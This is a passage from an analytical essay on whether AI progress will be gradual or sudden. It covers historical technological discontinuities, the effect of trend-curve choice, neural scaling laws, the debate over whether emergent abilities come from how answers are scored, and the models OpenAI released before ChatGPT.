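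Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. Chess programs improved so evenly that a point in 2008, four years ahead of the trend, stands out on the graph. AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to neural networks, was only a few years ahead of the trend, but the contest had only two earlier years of results.

### How thresholds and curves decide the answer

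Two researchers can disagree by centuries about the size of the jump an invention made, depending on what they measure and which curve they fit to past progress. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is an example. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the shipping trend, too little to count as a substantial jump.

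The aeroplane of 1903 could not cross the ocean. Aeroplanes got faster over the next sixteen years, but this did not affect the record for Atlantic crossing speed until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, and all the improvement since 1903 raised the record in a single day. This was a 351-year jump. AI Impacts also examined the speed records of aeroplanes themselves and found no jump of ten years or more before 1956, so whether the same invention produces a large jump depends on the measure.

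Long-range missiles are a more extreme case. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so a slow intercontinental missile could not have existed. Grace points out that anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aeroplane speeds could have predicted the jump, so a large discontinuity need not surprise a careful forecaster.

The size of the jump from nuclear weapons also depends on the measure, but hardly at all on the curve fitted to earlier progress. Grace (2015) found that the power of explosives relative to TNT had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times with the first nuclear weapons. At the earlier pace of more than 550 years per doubling, eleven doublings would have taken over 6,000 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates about 7,000 years, and more than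 3,000 with other reasonable trends.

The jump disappears when measured by cost. The group estimates that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 in 2014 dollars, excluding development, for each ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT cost a little over $10,000. These estimates are rough, and the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but they don't suggest that nuclear weapons suddenly made explosive power cheaper.

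Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes this jump from the one in Yudkowsky's analogy with AI, which happens inside a single nuclear pile. The 7,000-year figure describes progress from one weapon design to the next. AI Impacts attributes most of that progress to the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and the size of that gap doesn't depend directly on the chain reaction. The record of explosives therefore can't show that a threshold inside a machine usually causes a jump in technology.

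The choice of curve matters most with the *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel. When it launched in 1858, it was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the largest ships of the Royal Navy, because nobody had a full record of all ships. On an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years early by cargo capacity and 407 by weight.

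But the naval ships had been growing faster than an exponential. Their sizes fit a hyperbola better, a curve that steepens until it becomes infinite at a definite date. For cargo capacity, that date is about 1869. On that trend, ships of any size should have been expected within eleven years of 1858, so no ship in 1858 could have been more than eleven years early by capacity. The *Great Eastern* was eleven years early by capacity, the maximum possible on that trend, and thirteen years early by weight.

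This curve implies ships of infinite size in 1869, so its good fit to the past is a poor reason to trust it. The *Great Eastern* lost money, and it took 41 years for another passenger ship to exceed its length. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* uses that delay as the size of the jump, which gives yet another answer.

Sempere, a forecaster, found the same problem in records for travelling around the Earth. He compared Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight with the trend among aeroplanes. Gagarin was one year early on a linear trend, but 27.5 years early on a trend in which each halving of the time counts as equal progress. The second figure is more sensible, because the linear trend eventually predicts negative travel times, but only the first is below ten years.

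This matters for AI because Christiano's slow takeoff, in which doublings get ever shorter, is faster than exponential. Someone who fits an exponential to the early part of such a curve will be repeatedly surprised by the later part, even if progress goes exactly as Christiano predicted.

### Measures that start at zero

Every new product causes an infinite jump on some measure. The number of Xootr scooters, for example, was zero until the first one was made, so extrapolating from the past would never have predicted one. AI Impacts excludes such cases from its base rate because they are common and mean little. Broader measures, such as the total number of scooters or the cost of travelling a mile, usually hardly change.

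The group also ignores measures that nobody is trying to improve and measures that someone constructed to contain a jump. One of its examples is weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household found out which grocery store sold it cheapest.

The same caution applies to tests of AI. If every earlier system scored zero on a test, there is no trend to compare the first nonzero score with. One would have to check whether the system that achieved it also jumped on older, broader tests on which earlier systems had been improving.

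### A jump or a change of slope

The historical study found that jumps often occur together with lasting changes in the rate of progress, though progress may also return to its old pace after a jump. About 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace suggested that a jump is therefore a warning of more fast progress to come, but she called this a quick observation that needed checking.

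The rate of progress can also change without a jump. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars arrived and by 164 miles per hour a year afterwards. The new records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of the long-run linear trend.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. This is a change of slope, so each year at the new pace adds 7 points more than the old trend, or a little under one extra year of progress at the old rate. At 15 points a year, the best score would take more than eleven years to get ten years ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts would not count even that as a jump, because its method compares each record only with the one before it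 and eventually treats the faster pace as the new trend.

Sparse data can cause the opposite mistake, making a gradual acceleration between two readings look like a jump. Part of the group's data on book production, for example, has only one reading every hundred years. A claim that AI has jumped therefore needs data from shortly before the supposed jump.

One commenter on Sempere's work thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was almost useless, because with enough hindsight and archival research one can find a smooth curve behind almost anything, including the Industrial Revolution. The commenter thought it would be better to ask whether a change was abrupt for the large groups of people who had to respond to it, as progress in European shipbuilding was for the Aztecs. Sempere denied that he had smoothed over real jumps. He had counted wartime radar as a jump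 because it developed so fast, even though engineers had improved it through several versions.

The commenter is right that smooth progress doesn't protect people who aren't following it. How it affects them depends on their attention and preparation as well as on the technology. Someone who uses that effect to measure the technology can't tell whether the gradualists were wrong about AI or the public wasn't following it.

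### A higher estimate from fifty technologies

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it could not estimate how often an ordinary technology jumps. Sempere tried to estimate this in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He judged each technology himself, mostly from its Wikipedia article. Nineteen had a jump, thirteen might have had one, and eighteen probably had none. Twelve of the 50 technologies, or 24%, had a jump he called "big".

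He then guessed that a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four technologies out of 50, or roughly 10% by his rounding. For technologies with a big jump since the start of the Industrial Revolution, the average wait was 88 years, so he estimated a chance of about 1% a year. For AI, he raised his estimates to a 30% chance of at least one large, robust jump, at perhaps 2% a year if it happens at all. He said this adjustment was not principled.

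Multiplying Sempere's 10% by his 1% gives about 0.1% a year for an ordinary technology, the same as AI Impacts' figure. But AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and many of its records include long periods in which little happened. Sempere used a list that wasn't chosen that way, and he counted years from 1750 at the earliest. His results suggest that jumps in modern technology are uncommon, but much more common than the "extremely low base rate" AI Impacts assumed in 2018 would imply.

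A commenter who had worked on AI Impacts' study raised two doubts about Sempere's numbers. First, AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had a big jump, and had confirmed a jump in three. Second, many of Sempere's categories are broad. Robotics, for example, contains many separate technologies, so a jump somewhere in its history doesn't make a jump likely on any particular measure of robots. The commenter thought AI might itself be best treated as a broad category, in which case the higher rate would be about right. However, a jump in diagnosing cancer would be much less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

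### Why ten years is too much to ask of AI

On the ECI, ten years of progress at 15 points a year is 150 points. By Epoch AI's scores, the top score rose about 41 points between OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Globaia, a dashboard that uses another edition of the index, shows a rise of 52 points since GPT-4. A ten-year jump would have to be about three or four times as large as the whole rise since GPT-4, in a single advance. Using Epoch AI's slightly lower estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024 changes the result little. These comparisons, like those that follow, are arithmetic on published rates of progress, not estimates by the organisations that measured them.

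The research organisation METR measures AI systems by their time horizon. This is the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task would take a skilled person. If the time horizon doubles every 207 days, close to METR's long-run figure of about seven months, it doubles between 17 and 18 times in ten years, so it grows by a factor of about 200,000. A ten-year jump would take AI from tasks of one hour to tasks of 200,000 hours, about a hundred years of full-time work for one person.

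A commenter on Sempere's post had made a similar calculation about money. The commenter imagined that the United States had spent five years secretly building AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project and would finish the next day. The project would have cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects of the time. *AI and Compute*, an OpenAI analysis, had reported rapid growth in the computation used to train the largest AI systems. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase was worth slightly less than four years of progress, which was too little to count as a substantial discontinuity.

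A maximum score also limits how large a discontinuity a test can show. If the best score is 50% and has been rising by 15 points a year, even a perfect score the next day would represent only about three years of progress at the earlier rate. If scores have risen from 1% to 2% in a year, however, a score of 30% a year later counts as a jump of 27 years, though the earlier trend would be too short to call the jump robust. On such tests, the size of a discontinuity in years therefore depends heavily on how hard the test is.

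Christiano's estimate for AlphaZero was about ten years partly because Go programs had been improving slowly. When progress is as fast as it has been in language models, a ten-year jump is almost impossible, but a much smaller one could still leave governments and competitors no time to react. So if nobody finds a ten-year jump after 2022, the gradualists should get little credit for claim 1.

### Four signs of a discontinuity

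A fair test also needs signs of a discontinuity that could plausibly have appeared. Three such signs can supplement the ten-year bar, though their cut-offs are matters of judgement and do not come from AI Impacts. The table shows the size of each on the two measures, assuming that ECI rises 15 points a year and the time horizon doubles every 207 days. All jumps are in addition to the progress the trend already predicted.

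| Sign | On the ECI | On the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One advance worth ten or more years | 150 points | about 200,000 times longer |
| One release worth two or more years | 30 points | nearly 12 times longer |
| One developer more than a year ahead of all others | a lead of 15 points | a lead of more than 3 times |
| A sharp break on many measures at once | needs separate measures | needs separate measures |

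A two-year jump would take up half of the four years that Christiano's slow takeoff allows for world output to double. It would also be easy to distinguish from measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for o1-mini is only 5 points wide, from about 133 to 138. That model was one of the first reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a long chain of steps before they answer.

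Release dates can still be misleading. AI Impacts records progress at the date by which it had certainly happened, so if a developer keeps a model secret for a year before publishing it, steady work inside the company will look like a jump from outside. Before accepting a two-year jump, one should find out when the model first existed as well as when customers could use it.

A long lead for one developer would be evidence against the gradualists even if frontier AI improved smoothly overall. AI Impacts considered discontinuities important partly because they could give one party a decisive strategic advantage, and Christiano expected competition to prevent this. In his economic argument, a slightly worse AGI comes six months earlier, but no competitor could build it if a single company were regularly more than a year ahead.

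The fourth sign, a break on many measures at once, helps rule out a threshold of the Atlantic kind. A system may jump on one test merely because it has become reliable enough to finish the tasks, after years of improvement that the test couldn't measure. It is much less likely to cross separate thresholds in mathematics, programming, translation and scientific reasoning at once, unless something general has changed. Grace's intuition was that jumps in narrow trends should average out in broader ones, although she wasn't sure of it. Such a break would also be the closest match to what Garfinkel called sudden emergence.

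### What AI Impacts said would change its mind

In its 2018 page on AGI, AI Impacts described what evidence would make it take each argument for a discontinuity more seriously, much of it about evolution or the history of technology. For the argument from chimps and humans, the group wanted to know whether individual people are far better than apes at mental skills that evolution was selecting for. For the argument that a technology can start high on an important measure, it wanted an example of one that did so without causing a jump on any broader, older measure.

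Observations of AI itself bear more directly on three of the arguments. AI Impacts would have found an intelligence explosion more plausible if someone gave strong reasons to expect an unusually fast and persistent feedback loop of AI improving AI, and if quantitative models pointed to very fast growth. It would have reconsidered the idea of a threshold at human level if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow on some important dimension, since AI would then go from matching the weakest people to matching the strongest almost at once. The third observation, mentioned earlier, was a substantial jump in recent AI progress on a measure people had already worked on. The group said such a jump might raise its expectation of a discontinuity by more than the change in the base rate would justify, because it would also suggest that the people who expected jumps had good reasons they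 had failed to put into words.

In a list of research projects that Sempere quotes, AI Impacts called the Elo ratings of recent Go programs, adjusted for hardware, a particularly important case. The 2020 study did not include them. Programmers had worked on Go for decades. Anyone who counts the DeepMind systems behind Christiano's ten-year estimate as one advance should therefore conclude that AI had met AI Impacts' condition by 2021, and should have expected more jumps in the following years.

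## Smooth scaling laws and abilities that appear suddenly

The training error of language models falls along a smooth curve as developers use larger models, more text and more computation. Researchers call a formula fitted to such a curve a scaling law. These laws look like strong evidence for gradual progress, but researchers have also found abilities that appear suddenly in larger models. Both findings come from comparing models of different sizes, so drawing a conclusion from either about how AI progresses over the years takes a further step.

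### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The model gives every possible token a probability. Its error on each prediction, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.51 if that probability was 60% and 0.05 if it was 95%. Researchers average the loss over many tokens.

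In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They found that the loss follows a power law in each of three quantities (model size, dataset size and training compute), as long as the other two are plentiful. This means that every tenfold increase in one of them lowers the loss by the same percentage.

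| Quantity in short supply | Fitted loss | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% lower |
| Training tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% lower |
| Computation (C), in petaflop-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% lower |

A petaflop-day is the amount of computation done in one day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The formula for computation assumes that developers split it optimally between model size and data.

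Because the exponents are small, each doubling of the number of parameters lowers the loss by only 5%. The curves held over a hundred-millionfold range of computation and a millionfold range of model size, but only a little over a hundredfold range of data. Design details mattered little. For example, a 6-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model with about as many parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the curves were flattening, but expected them to flatten eventually, since even a perfect predictor cannot always guess the next word. Two of their formulas contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, a figure they thought could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They thanked Christiano and Cotra, among others, for discussions and feedback, so at least two participants in the takeoff debate knew this work well.

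### A better way to spend the same computation

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a single formula to more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant, 1.69, estimates the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The second and third terms are the penalties for limited model size and limited training.

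The formula implies that developers were training models that were too large on too little text. For a tenfold increase in computation, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about the same computation.

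With the published constants, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or about 1.99, for Gopher and 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, for Chinchilla. Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same 300 billion tokens would only have roughly matched Chinchilla's loss. The two losses differ by less than 3%, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher.

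The straight lines of 2020 fitted the data over many orders of magnitude but led to poor advice about the next models. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this partly to the earlier team training every model on the same number of tokens with the same schedule, and partly to its reliance on very small models. Their own formula has limits too. They noticed a slight curve in results that they had treated as a straight line, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original data well but predicts large models worse as the gap in computation between them and the models it was fitted to widens.

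### What OpenAI forecast about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. OpenAI fitted the formula a × C^b + c to the smaller models' losses, where C is training computation and c is the part of the loss that more computation cannot remove. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that training, and measured the loss on internal code kept out of the training data. OpenAI claimed "high accuracy", and its graph shows GPT-4 on the fitted line. But it published no figure for the error and withheld GPT-4's size and computation, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

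OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a test that comes closer to measuring a useful ability. The model writes short Python programs, and a program passes only if it works. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It then extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate from models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and recorded its predictions before training finished. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

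The method works only if small models solve each problem at least occasionally, because a success rate of zero cannot be extrapolated. It therefore excludes the problems on which a sudden new ability would show up most clearly.

OpenAI admitted that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had got worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. GPT-4 also scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, at about the 90th percentile of human candidates, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 213, at about the 10th. Human scores on the bar exam are close enough together that a 40% higher score overtakes most of the candidates. AI Impacts had said that a narrow human range like this would make it take a threshold at human level more seriously. Both models stayed below the 5th percentile in competitive programming and got the same low grade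 in English literature. The lack of progress in these two subjects fits Garfinkel's expectation that abilities arrive unevenly.

### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases that seem to contradict the smooth curves. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On graphs of these abilities, performance stays near random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rises steeply.

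In one test, models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion. Google's LaMDA models showed the same jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps also improved its answers only in models with more than roughly 100 billion parameters.

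One of their examples bears on Yudkowsky's test of whether language models would stop improving with size and need a new design. The Word in Context task asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, which looked like a small case of such a limit, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be responsible. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed, so scaling up the existing approach was enough, although the improvement came as a surprise.

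### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

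| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the score for whole answers rises from almost zero to more than half. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, the weakest of these models would probably get every answer wrong, and researchers would conclude that it lacked the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but their calculation reproduces the general shape of the published graphs.

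"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method explained sudden jumps in GPT-3 models' performance on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When it counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the sudden rise became smooth. When it kept the original scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported were scored either by exact agreement with a target text or by giving full credit for ranking the right option first. The paper also produced similar jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough measure.

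The jump in the ten-token example can still matter in practice. Someone copying a ten-digit account number needs all ten digits, so a model that gets nine right is no use. Smooth progress on single tokens can therefore make a product useful quite suddenly, as in the argument from payoff thresholds. But the scoring argument does weaken the claim that nobody could have seen the jump coming. HumanEval also scores programs as working or not, and OpenAI forecast most of those results by tracking small changes in the success rate.

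A long chain of steps also doesn't make the change abrupt by itself. Under the same assumption of independent errors, success on a 100-step task rises from 10% to 90% as the error rate per step falls by a factor of about 22. The factor is almost the same for a 10,000-step task. The longer task becomes possible later, but the transition takes about as long if error rates fall at a constant percentage rate. If error rates halved every year, the transition would take about four and a half years.

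### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. On six of their BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models that scored close to random. They still thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because they also saw sudden improvement on multiple-choice questions, where a model does not have to get a long answer exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, because a model gets no credit until it ranks the right option first. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

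On other tests, abilities still appeared suddenly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied the Brier score to MMLU and to C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese, using versions of models saved during training. Even by this measure, the models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then they improved. The probability they gave to the right answer changed at the same point. MMLU matters more for the takeoff debate because it covers so many subjects, though all its questions have the same format.

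Chance may explain some of the remaining jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeatedly trained models of the same size from different random starting points. On some tasks the results fell into two clusters, as some models acquired the ability and others didn't. The clusters also appeared with continuous measures. Suppose one run in ten succeeds at a certain size and nine in ten succeed at a larger size. The odds may have risen smoothly in between, but anyone who trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump. This matters for the largest models, which developers can usually afford to train only once.

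*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, concludes that the way abilities are scored explains some reported cases of sudden improvement but not all. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during a single training run. The review does not settle which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanism.

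### Forecasting results on particular tasks

If ability depended on loss in a regular way, a good forecast of loss would also be a good forecast of what a model can do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) tested this on 46 tasks from an earlier, fairly optimistic study. On 18 of the tasks (39%), accuracy changed with loss along a simple curve that researchers could extrapolate. On the other 28 (61%), results were noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse with scale, or improved suddenly. Most of these patterns make forecasting harder but involve no leap in ability, so the 61% is not the share of tasks on which abilities appeared suddenly.

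Small choices also changed the results. Models trained on one collection of web text looked better on a reading test than models trained on another when researchers measured loss on ordinary text, but worse when they measured loss on programming code. Lourie and colleagues also compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had used, and showed three on which the trends differed. On one test of common sense, accuracy rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. Lourie and colleagues used existing data and noted that better techniques might make such forecasts more reliable.

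Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast because they depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong options as well as to the right one, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model can become more confident in the right answer and still get the question wrong because its confidence in one wrong answer has grown even more.

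Later methods do better on average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the records of publicly available models. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. But an average over many tasks can hide a large error on one of them, such as a failure to predict a rare new ability.

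Researchers still disagree about how closely loss and ability are connected. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss performed quite differently. Even with the first finding, researchers could not predict which abilities come with a loss that no model has yet reached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that overall performance is improving steadily but specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably, and that experts disagree about how unpredictable they are.

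### From smooth loss to gradual takeoff

Scaling curves plot loss against computation, while the gradualists made predictions about time. Relating the two requires knowing how fast computation grows. By a common rough estimate, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, but the pace varies. Wei and colleagues' figures imply an eightfold increase from GPT-3 in 2020 to PaLM in 2022, or a little under threefold a year. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* implied growth of more than tenfold a year for an earlier period.

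With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for computation, loss falls by about 8% a year if computation grows fivefold annually, and by about 11% if it grows tenfold. A change in spending can therefore change the rate of progress without changing the scaling law, and it can also cause a jump. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss across a 10,000-fold gap in computation, which is nearly six years of growth at fivefold a year. If a developer had crossed that gap overnight, the new model would still have been on the smooth curve, but everyone else would have seen nearly six years of progress at once.

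Cost makes it unlikely that a developer will get far ahead of the trend by computation alone. Getting two years ahead would take 25 times as much computation as the trend predicts, and getting ten years ahead would take almost ten million times as much. In an industry where several companies already spend as much as they can raise, the first would be difficult and the second impossible. Progress is therefore likely to be gradual here because of budgets and competition, as Christiano's argument about crowded fields implies, with little added support from the smoothness of the curve.

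The same conversion makes many emergent abilities look less sudden. GPT-3 could handle three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit addition at 175 billion. The larger model used about 13 times as much computation, or more than a year and a half of growth, and OpenAI had trained no GPT-3 model in between. A rise that looks vertical on the graph could have taken many months if developers had scaled up their models steadily. The computation at which the abilities Wei and colleagues list for ordinary prompting first appear varies by a factor of nearly 200, or more than three years of growth. This is closer to Garfinkel's uneven arrival of separate skills than to a sudden emergence of general intelligence.

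Yudkowsky, however, never claimed that loss would jump. He too expected straight lines in the near term, and in his example of a nuclear pile, a smooth cause has a sudden effect. All-or-nothing scoring can also produce a sudden effect from a smooth cause, but a much milder one, because a success rate can't rise above 100% and, unlike a chain reaction, doesn't feed on itself. A self-improving AI's progress might feed on itself, and scaling laws for loss don't measure whether it would.

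Smooth improvement in loss therefore mainly supports the part of Christiano's argument that Yudkowsky already accepted, that a slightly worse system usually comes first. They disagreed about whether that system would have nearly the same abilities and effect on the world. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like changes in kind, just as steady economic growth doesn't reveal the inventions behind it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) argued that predictable improvement encourages developers to build larger models quickly, but that the models' unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee the consequences of using them.

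A scaling law also describes models built and trained in one particular way. Chinchilla got a lower loss than Gopher from about the same computation, mainly because its developers used scaling curves to find a better balance between model size and training data. They also made smaller changes to the training method, such as using a different algorithm to adjust the parameters, which helped in tests on smaller models. The formulas leave out the gains that reasoning models later got from using computation while answering, and they cannot predict how much an untried method would add.

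## ChatGPT and the sudden rise in public attention

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot on the web. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that it had 100 million users in January 2023, which would make it the fastest-growing internet service ever. What language models could do, how many people used them, and how much the press, investors and governments cared about them changed at very different speeds, although to many of ChatGPT's new users AI must have seemed to arrive overnight.

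### The models before ChatGPT

OpenAI had been giving outsiders access to closely related models for more than two years. It released GPT-3 in May 2020 and soon began selling access through an API, which lets programmers send text to the model from their own software and receive its reply.

| Date | What became available | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 through the API | Developers, after a wait |
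| January 2021 | An early InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions | API customers, as a beta test |
| 18 November 2021 | GPT-3 with no waiting list | Developers in supported countries |
| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT as the standard model | API customers |
| 15 March 2022 | text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model | API customers |
| November 2022 | text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3.5 model | API customers |
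| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, also a GPT-3.5 model | The public, free |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's announcements. The exact day in March 2022 comes from a forum post, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, about the features OpenAI released with text-davinci-002.

The early models had many users in the software industry. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3 by March 2021, and the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day. Tens of thousands of developers were building on it, many of them without a traditional background in AI or software engineering. When OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list, it also improved its Playground, where people who had signed up could try out prompts without writing a program. A curious person could therefore have tried a language model a year before ChatGPT,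 but only by signing up as a developer, paying for use and learning how to word a prompt.

### What ChatGPT added

OpenAI trained ChatGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method it had already used for InstructGPT. Trainers first wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's replies to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model to predict which replies people would prefer, and adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that this second model scored highly. OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a "sibling model" to InstructGPT, with slight differences in how the company collected the data. OpenAI had finished training the underlying GPT-3.5 model in early 2022.

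Christiano had helped develop this method as first author of a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and a co-author of the InstructGPT paper.

The launch post gives an example of the difference the new training made. A user asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT first pointed out that he had died in 1506 and then played along.

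This kind of training adds little to what a model knows. For InstructGPT, it used less than 2% of the computation and data that went into GPT-3's original training, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). OpenAI thought it mainly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out through careful prompting. Andrew Mayne, host of an OpenAI podcast (OpenAI, 2025), similarly recalled that GPT-3.5 had been out for months before ChatGPT's launch and that, on the company's tests, ChatGPT looked like "the same thing", with an interface that needed less careful prompting.

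OpenAI's launch post contains no benchmark scores, so the case for a small step rests on how the company built ChatGPT and on what insiders remember. One result from the InstructGPT work suggests a larger step. OpenAI's labelers, the people who ranked its outputs, preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. By their judgement, human feedback improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did, although scores on academic tests stayed about the same. But OpenAI announced this ten months before ChatGPT, and customers had by then been testing an early version of InstructGPT for a year, so any jump in usefulness came well before the public excitement.

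OpenAI already had a better model in development when it released ChatGPT. According to *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023), the company had spent 2022 working towards the release of GPT-4. ChatGPT was built on a model that had finished training earlier that year, so its release fell far short of two years of progress, the smallest single-release jump that would count as a sign of discontinuity.

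### How many people used it

*GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022) reports that GPT-3 had a million subscribed users within two years of its release. ChatGPT had a million users in five days. An estimate for January 2023 put it at 100 million users, and on 6 November 2023 OpenAI announced that it had 100 million weekly users (Gergely, *Inside OpenAI*). The January estimate appears to count everyone who used ChatGPT at some point in the month, so the two figures don't show that growth stopped for most of 2023.

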